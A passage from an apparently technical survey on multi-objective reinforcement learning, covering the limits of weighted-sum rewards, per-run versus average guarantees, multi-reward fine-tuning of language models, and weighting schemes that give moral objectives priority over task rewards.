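new weight = old weight − η × (share of time spent there − share required)

A neglected region gains weight until the agent goes there. During training the agent learns a good policy for every combination of weights, and in operation it switches between those policies as the weights change. In a simulated patrol with periods of ten steps, the agent alternated between always leaving one region and always staying in it. It spent exactly a third of its time in that region on average over all periods, though not in any single period. Under mild assumptions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every minimum with probability 1 if it runs for long enough. The guarantee holds only while the weights keep changing, so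 a designer cannot stop the process and deploy the latest policy.

The changing weights record past shortfalls, and this kind of memory can replace random choice entirely. An agent that repeats the cycle centre, first region, first region, centre, second region, second region also spends a third of its time in each place. Likewise, a household that alternates Comfort and Green days averages (5, 5) over every two days.

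Guarantees about long-run behaviour still allow bad stretches. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that aims for limits that hold almost surely. The method tracks the remaining safety budget in the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the budget. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty and thereby proves limits on total violations.

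### A good average and a bad day

Suppose the household needs a score of at least 3 on both objectives every day. The coin toss and alternating between the two plans both fail, because one score is 0 each day. Mixed meets the requirement, but no choice of weights selects it.

Acting at random cannot remove the limit under the per-run criterion. The value of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their values, so it can never exceed the value of the better policy. The convexity theorem does not help either, because two policies with the same frequencies have the same average returns but can have very different individual runs.

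Deschamps and colleagues illustrate this objection to mixture policies with their delivery truck. If the truck picks one of its two clients at random at the start of each run, it treats them equally on average, but in every run one client receives nothing and might end its contract. They also consider random policies ethically questionable or impossible where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. One treatment might prolong life but cause severe side effects, while another is gentle but less effective. A hospital that assigned them by coin toss could report a balanced average, but each patient would get one extreme, and two patients with the same condition and the same wishes could get different care. In other settings randomness is harmless or even useful, and Deschamps and colleagues mention a fleet of self-driving cars, where random routes keep the cars from all crowding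 onto the same road.

Averages can also hide this kind of harm in experiments. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent maximised a weighted sum of game score and a penalty for killing. A second had a limit on its average number of kills, enforced by an adjustable weight. A third maximised a per-run utility that counted the game score only while the run had no more than one kill. Singh and colleagues then compared versions of the three agents with similar average scores, over about 2,400 runs each.

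| Agent | Average score | Kills per 1,000 steps | Runs with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each run | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

On a plot of average score against average violations, all the methods lie on roughly the same front. Singh and colleagues expected this, because both averages are linear in the frequencies of states and actions, so some weighted sum can match any point on that front. They attribute the differences in the last two columns to the training objective. A control agent that had the same record of past rewards as the third agent but used a weighted sum did not show the improvement.

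The comparison with the weighted sum is harder to interpret than it looks, because that agent killed almost twice as often overall, which alone would produce more bad runs. The other two agents had similar averages, and the gap between their shares of bad runs is small. That gap was much larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. There, 55% of runs went more than one unit over the limit with a constraint on the average, against 10% with a budget for each run. However, one training run in that task collapsed, and the study used only one game and three training runs per setting. Singh and colleagues also accept that averages are the right target for something like a power budget.

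Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build the concern about individual runs into the definition of optimality by extending Pareto optimality from average returns to the whole distribution of returns. The extension is meant for uses such as autonomous driving, where users care about more than the average.

### When the limit binds

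If the user's utility is a weighted sum, the limit never matters, because the right weights select a policy the user considers best. For any other utility that rises with every objective, whether it matters depends on what the user judges, which policies the agent may use and the shape of the front.

| The user judges | Randomising or alternating | Front | What fixed weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|
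| Averages | Acceptable | Bulges outwards everywhere | Reach every compromise |
| Averages | Acceptable | Has flat segments | Make every compromise optimal, but only tied with others on a flat segment |
| Averages | Unacceptable | Has dents | Miss every compromise in a dent |
| Each run | No help | Any shape | Miss the user's best policy unless it also has the highest average weighted sum for some weights |

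The exception in the last row can matter. For example, if Mixed scored (6, 6), equal weights would give the household at least 3 on both objectives every day without anyone having to state that requirement.

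## Does the limit show up when language models are trained?

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so if people judge it by its average scores, it counts as an agent that may randomise. Papers on fine-tuning still often cite the limit of weighted sums as the reason for a new method. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights provably miss part of the front and call this "especially critical" for language models. In most of the published experiments, including theirs, the problem seems instead to be that training often fails to find the best policy for the given weights.

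### One score from several reward models

Fine-tuning starts from a language model that can already write. A reward model, which is a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses, predicts how well people would rate a new one. Developers may use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and score a response y to a prompt x with a weighted sum:

s(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + wₘ·rₘ(x, y)

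Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here p stands for the model's probabilities over responses and p₀ for those of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the model's own responses. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model drifts, and β sets how much drift costs. (Some methods, such as Safe RLHF, put a limit on harm instead of a weight.)

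For a single prompt, the best distribution has a simple form:

p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(s(x, y)/β)

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the same formula for one training step, with the current model in place of p₀.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A full answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a cautious answer with general warnings scores 4 and 4. These answers correspond to the household's three plans. With equal weights, the formula gives the following shares of cautious answers.

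| Penalty β | Cautious answers if the starting model gives 33% | Cautious answers if it gives 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 94.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A strong penalty largely preserves the compromise if the starting model already tends to produce it, but when the penalty is weak, training on the weighted sum eliminates it.

### Why the full set of distributions has no dents

The average reward on an objective is linear in the probabilities of the responses, and a mixture of two distributions over responses is also a distribution over responses. So the front is convex over all distributions. This is the easiest case of Lu, Herman and Yu's convexity result, in which a run lasts one step.

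The drift penalty doesn't change this. If each objective has the same penalty, a mixture of two distributions has a penalised score at least as high as the average of their scores, because the KL divergence of a mixture never exceeds the average of the two divergences. The penalty also removes the ties on flat segments, as the entropy bonus does in CAPQL.

Lu, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the mapping from parameters to scores, which random text generation makes "highly non-linear and non-convex". The mapping does have these properties, but they do not make the front curve inward. For example, a model with one parameter θ might give the full answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise refuse. Values of −2, 0 and 2 for θ give probabilities of about 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as θ increases, but every resulting pair of scores lies on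 the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

A real dent must have another cause. The network may be unable to represent some distributions, or people may judge each response individually rather than judging the average across responses. Failed training can also leave gaps that look like dents.

The first of these is possible in principle. Lu and Jiang note that the distributions a language model can produce form a non-convex subset of all distributions. To imitate a coin toss between two models, a single network would have to contain both and infer from the words so far which one to follow. A small network may be unable to do this, but a company can keep both models and toss a coin to choose between them at the start of each conversation.

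Averaging the parameters of the two models takes less computation but has weaker guarantees. By the formula above, the best distribution for intermediate weights multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales them, but averaging the parameters does not necessarily produce this distribution. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that merged models can fall short of Pareto optimality under almost all penalties of this family, including the usual KL penalty.

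### Networks too small for their tasks

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) works out a case where a network's limited size does create dents. The network is linear, with a shared layer of q units and a separate output for each of k prediction tasks. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' errors.

If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. Hu and colleagues add that the same holds for non-linear networks if they are wide enough.

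If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared layer. With one unit, the layer represents a single direction, and a task's score is the square of the overlap between that direction and the task's ideal predictions. Squaring discards the sign of the overlap, so the possible scores form a union of 2^(k−1) surfaces, one for each pattern of signs (reversing every sign gives the same surface). In the three-task example that Hu and colleagues plot, three of the four surfaces meet at a Pareto-optimal point where all tasks do about equally well. No weights can select this point because the surfaces slope in different directions there, and for any weights, the weighted sum increases along at least one of them.

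The front avoids such crossings exactly when it lies on one surface. For a single shared unit, this happens if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, because one flip is enough. Three tasks whose pairwise correlations are all negative cannot meet it, because each flip changes the sign of two of the three correlations, which always leaves an odd number of them negative.

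In a series of experiments, well-tuned weights had matched or beaten specialised multi-task methods. In response, Hu and colleagues found that, on a real dataset, the specialised methods could reach balanced solutions that weights could not.

Their result carries over to chatbots only in part. In their network each task has its own output, so extra width can satisfy all of them. A chatbot gives one response, which every reward model scores, and extra capacity can't make a refusal informative. A larger model comes closer to representing every possible distribution over responses, so its Pareto front should lose its dents. But the front shrinks to a point only if one response can satisfy every objective.

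### What a dent would look like in the results

When all weights are positive and training succeeds, no other policy can dominate the result. So if a new method beats a weighted sum on every objective, the weighted-sum model had not reached the best policy for its own weights, and better training could have improved it. Evidence of a dent would instead be an outcome that lies below the line between two weighted-sum outcomes but that no available policy dominates. Shah and Jeewa's third solution in Deep Sea Treasure is an example.

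A fair test of the limit in language models compares models that have drifted equally far from their starting point, because a model that drifts further can score higher on every reward. Small differences on a test set may also be due to chance. *Panacea* (2024) points out that nobody can compute the true Pareto-optimal solutions for a language model. It instead compares its single adjustable model with models trained separately for each list of weights, but both may miss the same solutions because both rely on weights.

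### Rewards that change during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the Math500 set of mathematics problems. They rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each scored 0 or 1 by fixed rules. One of their two methods keeps the user's weights but multiplies the whole reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume)

so that training takes larger steps after it finds a new non-dominated result. They compared it with fixed weights under three training algorithms. The results below are for GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and rates each answer against the rest of its group. Each entry averages the non-dominated models from one training setup.

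| Weight on accuracy | Fixed weights: accuracy / tokens / clarity | Hypervolume-guided: accuracy / tokens / clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| 0.334 | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| 0.25 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |

Across all three algorithms, the guided method beat the fixed-weight models on every objective in four of nine comparisons. By the test above, those wins show that the fixed-weight models had room to improve, but they are not evidence about dents. The method could hardly escape a dent anyway, because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number, which leaves their proportions and the best policy unchanged. GRPO's standard form also divides each answer's score by the spread of scores in its group, which cancels the common factor. If the experiment used that form, the differences in the table come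 from chance or from details of the implementation.

In the fixed-weight column, accuracy rose slightly when its weight was halved from 0.5 to 0.25, while answers got shorter and clarity improved. If the objectives competed, accuracy should have fallen. The gaps are small, and the simplest reading is that these objectives hardly conflict. A short, clear and correct solution earns the full reward on all three. If every problem has such a solution, the Pareto front over all distributions is a single point, which is the optimum for any positive weights.

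The other method of Lu, Wang and colleagues does change the proportions, giving more weight to the objectives whose training contributes most to overall improvement. Its results lie beyond those of all three fixed-weight baselines. The improvement again comes from better training, because results from a dent would lie between those of the baselines.

### Easy objectives that crowd out hard ones

In February 2026 Yining Lu, that paper's first author, attributed the problem to training. He and Jiang tested seven established methods on the same three objectives, including fixed weights, the Chebyshev rule, a method with adjustable constraint weights, and dynamic weighting. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, all much smaller than the model in the earlier study. On some models, every method improved some objectives while others got worse.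 On one model, for instance, fixed and dynamic weights improved brevity and clarity, but accuracy quickly fell.

Lu and Jiang explain this with a formula for a small training step of size η:

change in average reward on objective m ≈ η × covariance of rₘ and s

An objective improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. This covariance depends on which responses the model currently produces, so its sign can change during training. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer.

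| Answer | Accurate | Concise | Clear | Score at equal weights | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clear, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Long, muddled, right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Short, clear, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

The covariance between accuracy and the overall score is −0.067, so training makes the model less accurate at first. If training followed the exact formula at every step, accuracy would fall from 50% to 37.5%, then rise towards 100% as the third kind of answer came to dominate. But a model that never produces the third kind cannot learn it, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. The weights are fine in both cases, because the highest-scoring answer is also the best on every objective.

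Lu and Jiang's analysis of convergence is consistent with this. Training can stall when the model gives the best response too little probability, when that response scores only slightly better than the others, or when the learning signals from different words cancel out. Their remedy tracks each objective's covariance and raises the objective's weight while its covariance is below a target. It kept all three objectives in reasonable balance, although the method with adjustable constraint weights was sometimes slightly more accurate on two of the models.

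This failure is an optimisation difficulty. The objectives did not conflict by the usual gradient-based tests, and some models improved on every objective under the same procedure. The Chebyshev rule also failed, even though it can reach points on non-convex parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums cannot.

### Choosing a better direction for each update

Several papers look at the gradients, the directions in which small parameter changes would raise each reward. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026), the most recent to make the argument, says that adding weighted gradients for accuracy and for user interest can introduce a component that undoes progress on accuracy.

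If two gradients of length 1 are at an angle of 120 degrees and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, following their weighted sum improves the first objective but worsens the second. Equal weights would improve both. If no direction improves every objective, the policy has reached a Pareto-stationary point, and no method can make a small update without worsening at least one objective.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method based on this idea. RACO starts from the weighted gradient and corrects it towards a direction that helps the objective doing worst. It caps each objective's share in the correction at the user's weight, so that a minor objective cannot dominate the correction. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response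 relative to the starting model.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs of summaries, the better one was also longer. When one objective had a weight of 0.8, plain weighting and another method, AMoPO, generally improved that objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. In a second experiment, Qwen and Gemma models were trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO won between 53% and 77% of its comparisons with the baselines at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and between 47% and 71% at equal weights.

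Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning a point where the gradient of that loss is zero. Plain weighting aims for the same kind of point, so RACO improves on it by taking a better route or stopping at a better point, but cannot reach compromises that weights exclude.

Their loss also gives weights more control than a weighted reward would. Consider one fully conflicting pair, and let q be the probability that DPO's formula assigns to the better summary winning. With a weight of w on quality, the loss is

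−w log q − (1 − w) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = w. A weight of 0.8 asks for a probability of 0.8, and a small change in the weight asks for a small change in the model.

A method that never lets any objective get worse can also stop too early. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes training that settles on a cautious compromise when a better one lies across a "valley", where a minority objective must get worse for a while. This valley is an obstacle during training rather than a dent in the Pareto front, because the policy beyond it may be better for everyone. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method, PAMA, reaches a Pareto-stationary point, which is necessary for Pareto optimality but does not guarantee it. PAMA reached an accuracy of only 0.34 to 0.38 in Lu, Wang and colleagues' experiment, though they had to rebuild it from its published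 description because its code was not public.

### Non-linear rules that failed in training

If the geometric limit on weights matters in practice, non-linear rules should help. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried several in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and abandoned them. They worked with simulated robots and other control tasks, but their training algorithm, PPO, is also commonly used to train language models.

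PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio has moved more than 20% in the direction that the reward favours, PPO clips the update and the action stops contributing. Most multi-objective versions combine the objectives before this step. Suppose an action did better than expected by 1 on one objective and worse by 0.9 on another, and its probability has already risen by more than 20%. With equal weights the combined signal is +0.05, so PPO clips it and the action has no effect on the update. Ambadkar and colleagues clip each objective separately and apply the weights afterwards. The first objective is then clipped, but the second still contributes −0.45, which pushes the probability back down.

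The experiment compared three orders of operation, using training runs of 1.5 million steps and five random seeds. The entries are hypervolumes in units of 100,000.

| Order | Humanoid | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, then clip | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Normalise, weight, then clip | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Clip each objective, then weight | 3.76 | 1.91 | 1.30 |

All three use weighted sums, so the gains come from optimisation. Ambadkar and colleagues draw the same conclusion and accept that their method would still miss the concave part of a front like Deep Sea Treasure's.

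Their non-linear variants included a smooth maximum over the objectives, weights inspired by Nash bargaining, and a pull towards good solutions found earlier. All of them made training unstable or lost the advantage that motivated them. Their explanation is that PPO's clipping limit suits a fixed, linear signal, whereas a non-linear rule changes the size of updates from batch to batch. They describe the smooth maximum as favouring the objective that is doing worst. But if the terms in the printed formula are gains to maximise, as they are elsewhere in the paper, it favours the objective gaining most. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-chosen non-linear rule could reach a dent.

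Training with such rules has worked elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found that a smoothed Chebyshev rule gave the most robust hypervolume on their most strongly non-convex fronts, even though they had to estimate the ideal point during training. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypervolume of 1.00 for a simulated running robot trained with a rule of the same name, against 1.24 with weights. However, the paper's printed formula approximates the largest weighted score, whereas the Chebyshev rule uses the largest shortfall, so the lower result may not be evidence about the Chebyshev rule at all. Non-linear rules are evidently harder to combine with some algorithms than with others.

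### A claim to have found both problems

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) reports that both difficulties occur in the same task. It studies models that take a user's weights for helpfulness and harmlessness as an input. It describes an "optimization gap", where conflicting gradients make behaviour fragmented as the weights change, and a "geometric gap", where weighted sums cannot recover non-convex regions of the Pareto front. Fixing only one gap was not enough in its setting. It proposes combining a scoring rule suited to the shape of the front with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new preferences.

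Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct support for a geometric limit. An improvement after switching to a non-linear rule would not prove that the limit exists, because the new rule also changes the gradients and may be easier to train with. Stronger evidence would be a compromise policy whose scores fall below the line joining those of two thoroughly trained weighted-sum models, if the same network could not represent a better policy. Even that would concern only what one network can represent, because choosing between the two models by coin toss would still beat the compromise on average.

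### When each response has to be acceptable

The limit does apply when people judge responses one at a time. Someone who asks about household chemicals gets only one reply, so a chatbot that gives dangerous detail half the time and refuses the other half is worse than its average score of (5, 5) suggests.

This is easier to fix for single responses than in most of reinforcement learning. Lu and Jiang treat a whole response as one action that ends the run, so there are no earlier or later rewards to combine, and the Bellman equation's trouble with non-linear rules disappears. A designer can apply the Chebyshev rule to each response's scores and use the result as an ordinary reward. With equal weights, the rule picks the cautious answer, just as it picked the Mixed plan, so the best policy without a drift penalty is to give that answer every time. The problem returns in long conversations if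 the scores of several replies have to be judged together.

In a related approach, *UC-MOA* (2025) trains a model to follow one of many utility functions, each representing a different kind of preference, instead of a raw list of weights. It aims for Pareto optimality over the whole distribution of outcomes, the concept Cai and colleagues introduced for other agents.

The usual way of reporting results would miss this kind of harm. Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness typically plot the average score for each objective over many prompts. Without any randomness, a model can reach (5, 5) by answering half of the risky questions in full and refusing the rest, which puts it at the same point as a model whose every reply scores (5, 5). To tell them apart, researchers would have to report how often a single response falls below an acceptable level, as Singh and colleagues did for runs of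 their survival game.

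## Can a weighted sum express moral priorities?

A household can reasonably give up some comfort for lower emissions, or the reverse, but many moral demands do not allow such trade-offs. A robot sent to buy something should not steal it, however much time the theft would save. A weighted sum seems to be the wrong form for such a priority, because it sets a rate at which each objective can be traded for the others. Economists and decision theorists nevertheless have good arguments for adding objectives together, and in some problems the right weights can enforce a strict ranking of values.

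### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that also applies to groups of objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state it for a finite set of outcomes under three assumptions:

1. Each person has a utility function and ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The group also has a utility function and ranks gambles in the same way.
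3. If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the group also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive. The theorem does not determine how large they are.

In the household's case, the two objectives replace the people. A daily coin toss between Comfort and Green averages (5, 5), and so does a plan that scores (5, 5) every day. The third assumption requires the household to value the two equally, and applying the same requirement to every other gamble leaves only weighted sums. A household that multiplies each day's scores values the steady plan at 25 and the coin toss at 0. It violates the assumption for a sensible reason, which is that a warm night does not make up for a freezing one. People who judge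 each run separately will therefore dispute the third assumption, while people with strict moral priorities have to reject the second.

### When separate utilities add up

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe a weaker condition, additive independence, in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). It holds if a person's ranking of gambles depends only on the chances of each score on each objective taken separately, and not on which scores occur together. The utility function then has the form

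u = k₁·u₁(r₁) + … + kₘ·uₘ(rₘ)

where k₁ to kₘ are weights and each uᵢ may be a curve.

We can test additive independence by offering the household two coin tosses. One leads to (10, 10) or (0, 0), the other to (10, 0) or (0, 10). In both tosses, each objective has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, so additive independence requires the household to be indifferent between them. A household that multiplies its scores fails the test, because it values the first toss at 50 and the second at 0. The per-run agent that Singh and colleagues trained in their survival game also fails, because its limit on kills, which has the same form as many moral constraints, makes it matter whether a high score and the killing occur in the same run.

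When the condition holds, applying a curve to each score before adding makes the sum more flexible. If the household's utility is the sum of the square roots of the scores, each weighted by 0.5, Mixed has a utility of 2, while Comfort and Green have about 1.6 each. An additive rule can therefore choose Mixed, although no weighting of the raw scores would.

The curve is hard to turn into a reward because the square root has to apply to the whole day's total. Skalse and Abate study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if two such rewards rank all conceivable runs identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a straight-line function of the other, so no Markov reward can add the curve. As with other non-linear rules, a designer can avoid this limit by including the running totals in the state and giving the whole utility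 as reward at the end.

### Weights that enforce a ranking

A strict ranking of values compares policies by the most important value first and uses lower values only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) showed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* that a weighted sum can give moral objectives priority over the task. Their method, ethical embedding, starts with separate task and moral rewards and computes weights under which every optimal policy is morally best. An ordinary algorithm can then train an agent on the single combined reward.

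Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, and its moral return falls by 1 if it injures someone.

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Sum at moral weight 30 | Sum at moral weight 40 | Sum at moral weight 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Hasty | 60 | −1 | 30 | 20 | 9 |

Hasty wins at a weight of 30, but Careful wins at any weight above 35. The task reward still counts, since it puts Careful ahead of Idle. In general, the moral weight has to exceed the following ratio for every policy with a lower moral return than the best:

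(task return gained by switching to it) / (moral return lost)

If task returns vary by at most 50 and the best moral return beats the next best by at least 1, this ratio is at most 50. Any weight above 50 is then enough, even if the designer knows nothing else about the policies. The core of the existence proof is that a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so some weight exceeds all the ratios.

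Dents in the front are no obstacle here, because strict priority selects the outcome with the highest moral score rather than a compromise like Mixed. That outcome lies at one end of the front, where a steep enough line always touches it.

The original method uses two moral rewards, one that penalises breaking norms and one that rewards praiseworthy acts. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep them separate so that an agent cannot collect praise while ignoring norms. But their solution gives both the same weight, so the protection comes instead from the assumption that some policy achieves the best possible score on both at once. If a robot could rescue a second person only by breaking a norm, no policy would meet that condition and the theorem would not apply.

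Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) remove this restriction in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They accept any strict ranking of values and treat the agent's own task as one of them, the value of achievement, which may not be ranked first. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are best for some choice of positive weights.
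2. Pick the one that comes first in the ranking of values.
3. Use linear programming to find the cheapest weights under which this policy beats all the others by a small margin.

If people later change the ranking, only the last two steps need repeating. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) develop the approach further in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, where a simulated car's behaviour depends on how its values are ranked.

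### What the guarantee depends on

The 2023 paper illustrates the method with a car driving to its destination on a small grid. The objectives are ranked with safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 points of achievement for arriving and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach the destination. It loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 points of comfort for driving over a bumpy cell. Fourteen policies are best for some choice of weights. Of these, the policy that best follows the ranking has returns of 6 for achievement, 0 for comfort and 0 for safety. The policy that maximises achievement alone has returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety.

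The algorithm gave achievement a weight of 1, comfort 0.75 and safety 0.55, so the most important value has the smallest weight. This works on this grid because the car can avoid both bumps and pedestrians. On a street where it had to hit one or the other, the same weights would make it hit the pedestrian, because a collision loses 5.5 weighted points and a bump loses 7.5. It would also hit a pedestrian to save six steps. The linear program minimises the weighted return of the chosen policy, which is 6 for any weights on comfort and safety, so a much larger safety weight would have met its objective equally well.

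The guarantee therefore holds only for the environment in the designer's model. The required moral weight can even depend on where the agent starts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the original method to a simulation where an agent must avoid pushing people and rescue those in danger. The required weight was 0.53 when every run began in the same state, but 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from any state.

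The method also needs a clear gap between the best moral return and the next best. If a policy raises the chance of an injury by one in a thousand, the gap in the robot example shrinks to 0.001 and the safe bound on the weight grows from 50 to 50,000. Very large weights can make learning harder, as the study of simulated arm movements found for the weight on effort.

Computation time is another limit. On synthetic grids with seven cells in each direction, the 2023 algorithm took about 6 seconds with four objectives but almost five hours with seven. Nearly all of that time went into the first step. For problems with several agents, Marchesini, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) say the exact method is applicable only to small problems and use deep reinforcement learning instead.

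Finally, the moral rewards have to be right. The agent in the rescue simulation learned that it did not need to hurry to a person in danger as long as it arrived in time. That is optimal if the reward counts only successful rescues, but many people would want a margin for error. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that changing the reward function was the most common way to make agents behave ethically, but most papers did not state which ethical theory they followed. Few teams shared test environments, and most compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component.

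### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

Ethical embedding relies on a smallest possible difference in moral score, which many scoring scales lack. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward that adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for retrieving useful material to an answer score between 0 and 1. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.6 with no bonus loses to one that scores 0.5 with the full bonus. The designers wanted some trade-off, and when choosing the size of the bonus they checked 2,617 pairs of unequal answers for cases where it reversed the ranking. Strict priority for the answer score would require a bonus smaller than the smallest difference between two unequal scores, and a continuous scale has no smallest difference.

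The same problem can affect the best policy itself. Suppose a robot that drives s above the safe speed limit gains s points on its task and loses s² points of moral return. With a moral weight of w, the robot maximises s − ws², so it drives 1/(2w) above the limit. A weight of 50 reduces the excess speed to 0.01 and the moral loss to 0.0001, which is close enough to zero for many purposes. But no finite weight reduces either to exactly zero, so the weighted sum does not give the moral objective strict priority.

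The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out strict priority. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under strict moral priority, the delivery robot's policies rank Careful first, then Idle, then Hasty. Any gamble between Careful and Hasty that includes some chance of Hasty carries a risk of injury, so it ranks below Idle. Without that chance, the gamble is the same as Careful, which ranks above Idle, so no gamble between Careful and Hasty is exactly as good as Idle.

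A weighted sum always has such a point. At a moral weight of 51, a policy that is Careful 99% of the time and Hasty 1% of the time scores 24.84, above Idle's 10. The policy would rank below Idle only if the weight exceeded 1,535. If the chance of Hasty were 0.1%, the weight would have to exceed 15,035, and the required weight grows without limit as the chance shrinks toward zero.

More complicated formulas do not help if both scores are continuous. Each level of moral return would need its own interval of utility numbers, to leave room for different task returns at that level. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate interval for every level.

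This argument can also count against strict priority. If Careful had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, strict priority would make the robot stay idle. People accept similar risks when they drive to a shop, and few would call that immoral. For risks that small, a very large penalty for injury may describe people's views better than an absolute ban.

### Ranking every policy or only the best

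Skalse and Abate reach a negative conclusion about weights in general. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies based on their average returns. A single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if some weighted sum of the objectives does too. This result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with runs in place of outcomes, but it allows infinitely many runs and includes only the gambles that some policy can produce.

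They apply the result to four rules that designers might want.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the top objective, with the next one breaking ties | No two objectives rank policies in different ways, apart from exact opposites |
| Worst objective | By the lowest of the average returns | One objective is always the lowest |
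| Number of minimums met | By how many objectives reach their threshold | No threshold separates any two policies |
| One minimum | By the first objective up to its threshold, then by the second | The threshold is always met or out of reach, or both objectives rank policies identically |

The first row is compatible with ethical embedding, despite the apparent contradiction, because embedding only has to get the best policy right. Skalse and Abate consider it trivial that, by this weaker standard, a Markov reward can express any task whose target is a stationary, deterministic policy.

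An example from the 2023 embedding paper shows the difference. It has four actions and three values, listed here in order of priority.

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Sum at weights 4, 3, 1 | Sum at equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 47 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 | 10 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 8 |

Strict priority ranks the actions in the order A, B, C, D. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 3 and 1 gives the same order. Equal weights also put A first but put B last, even though B ties for the best score on the most important value.

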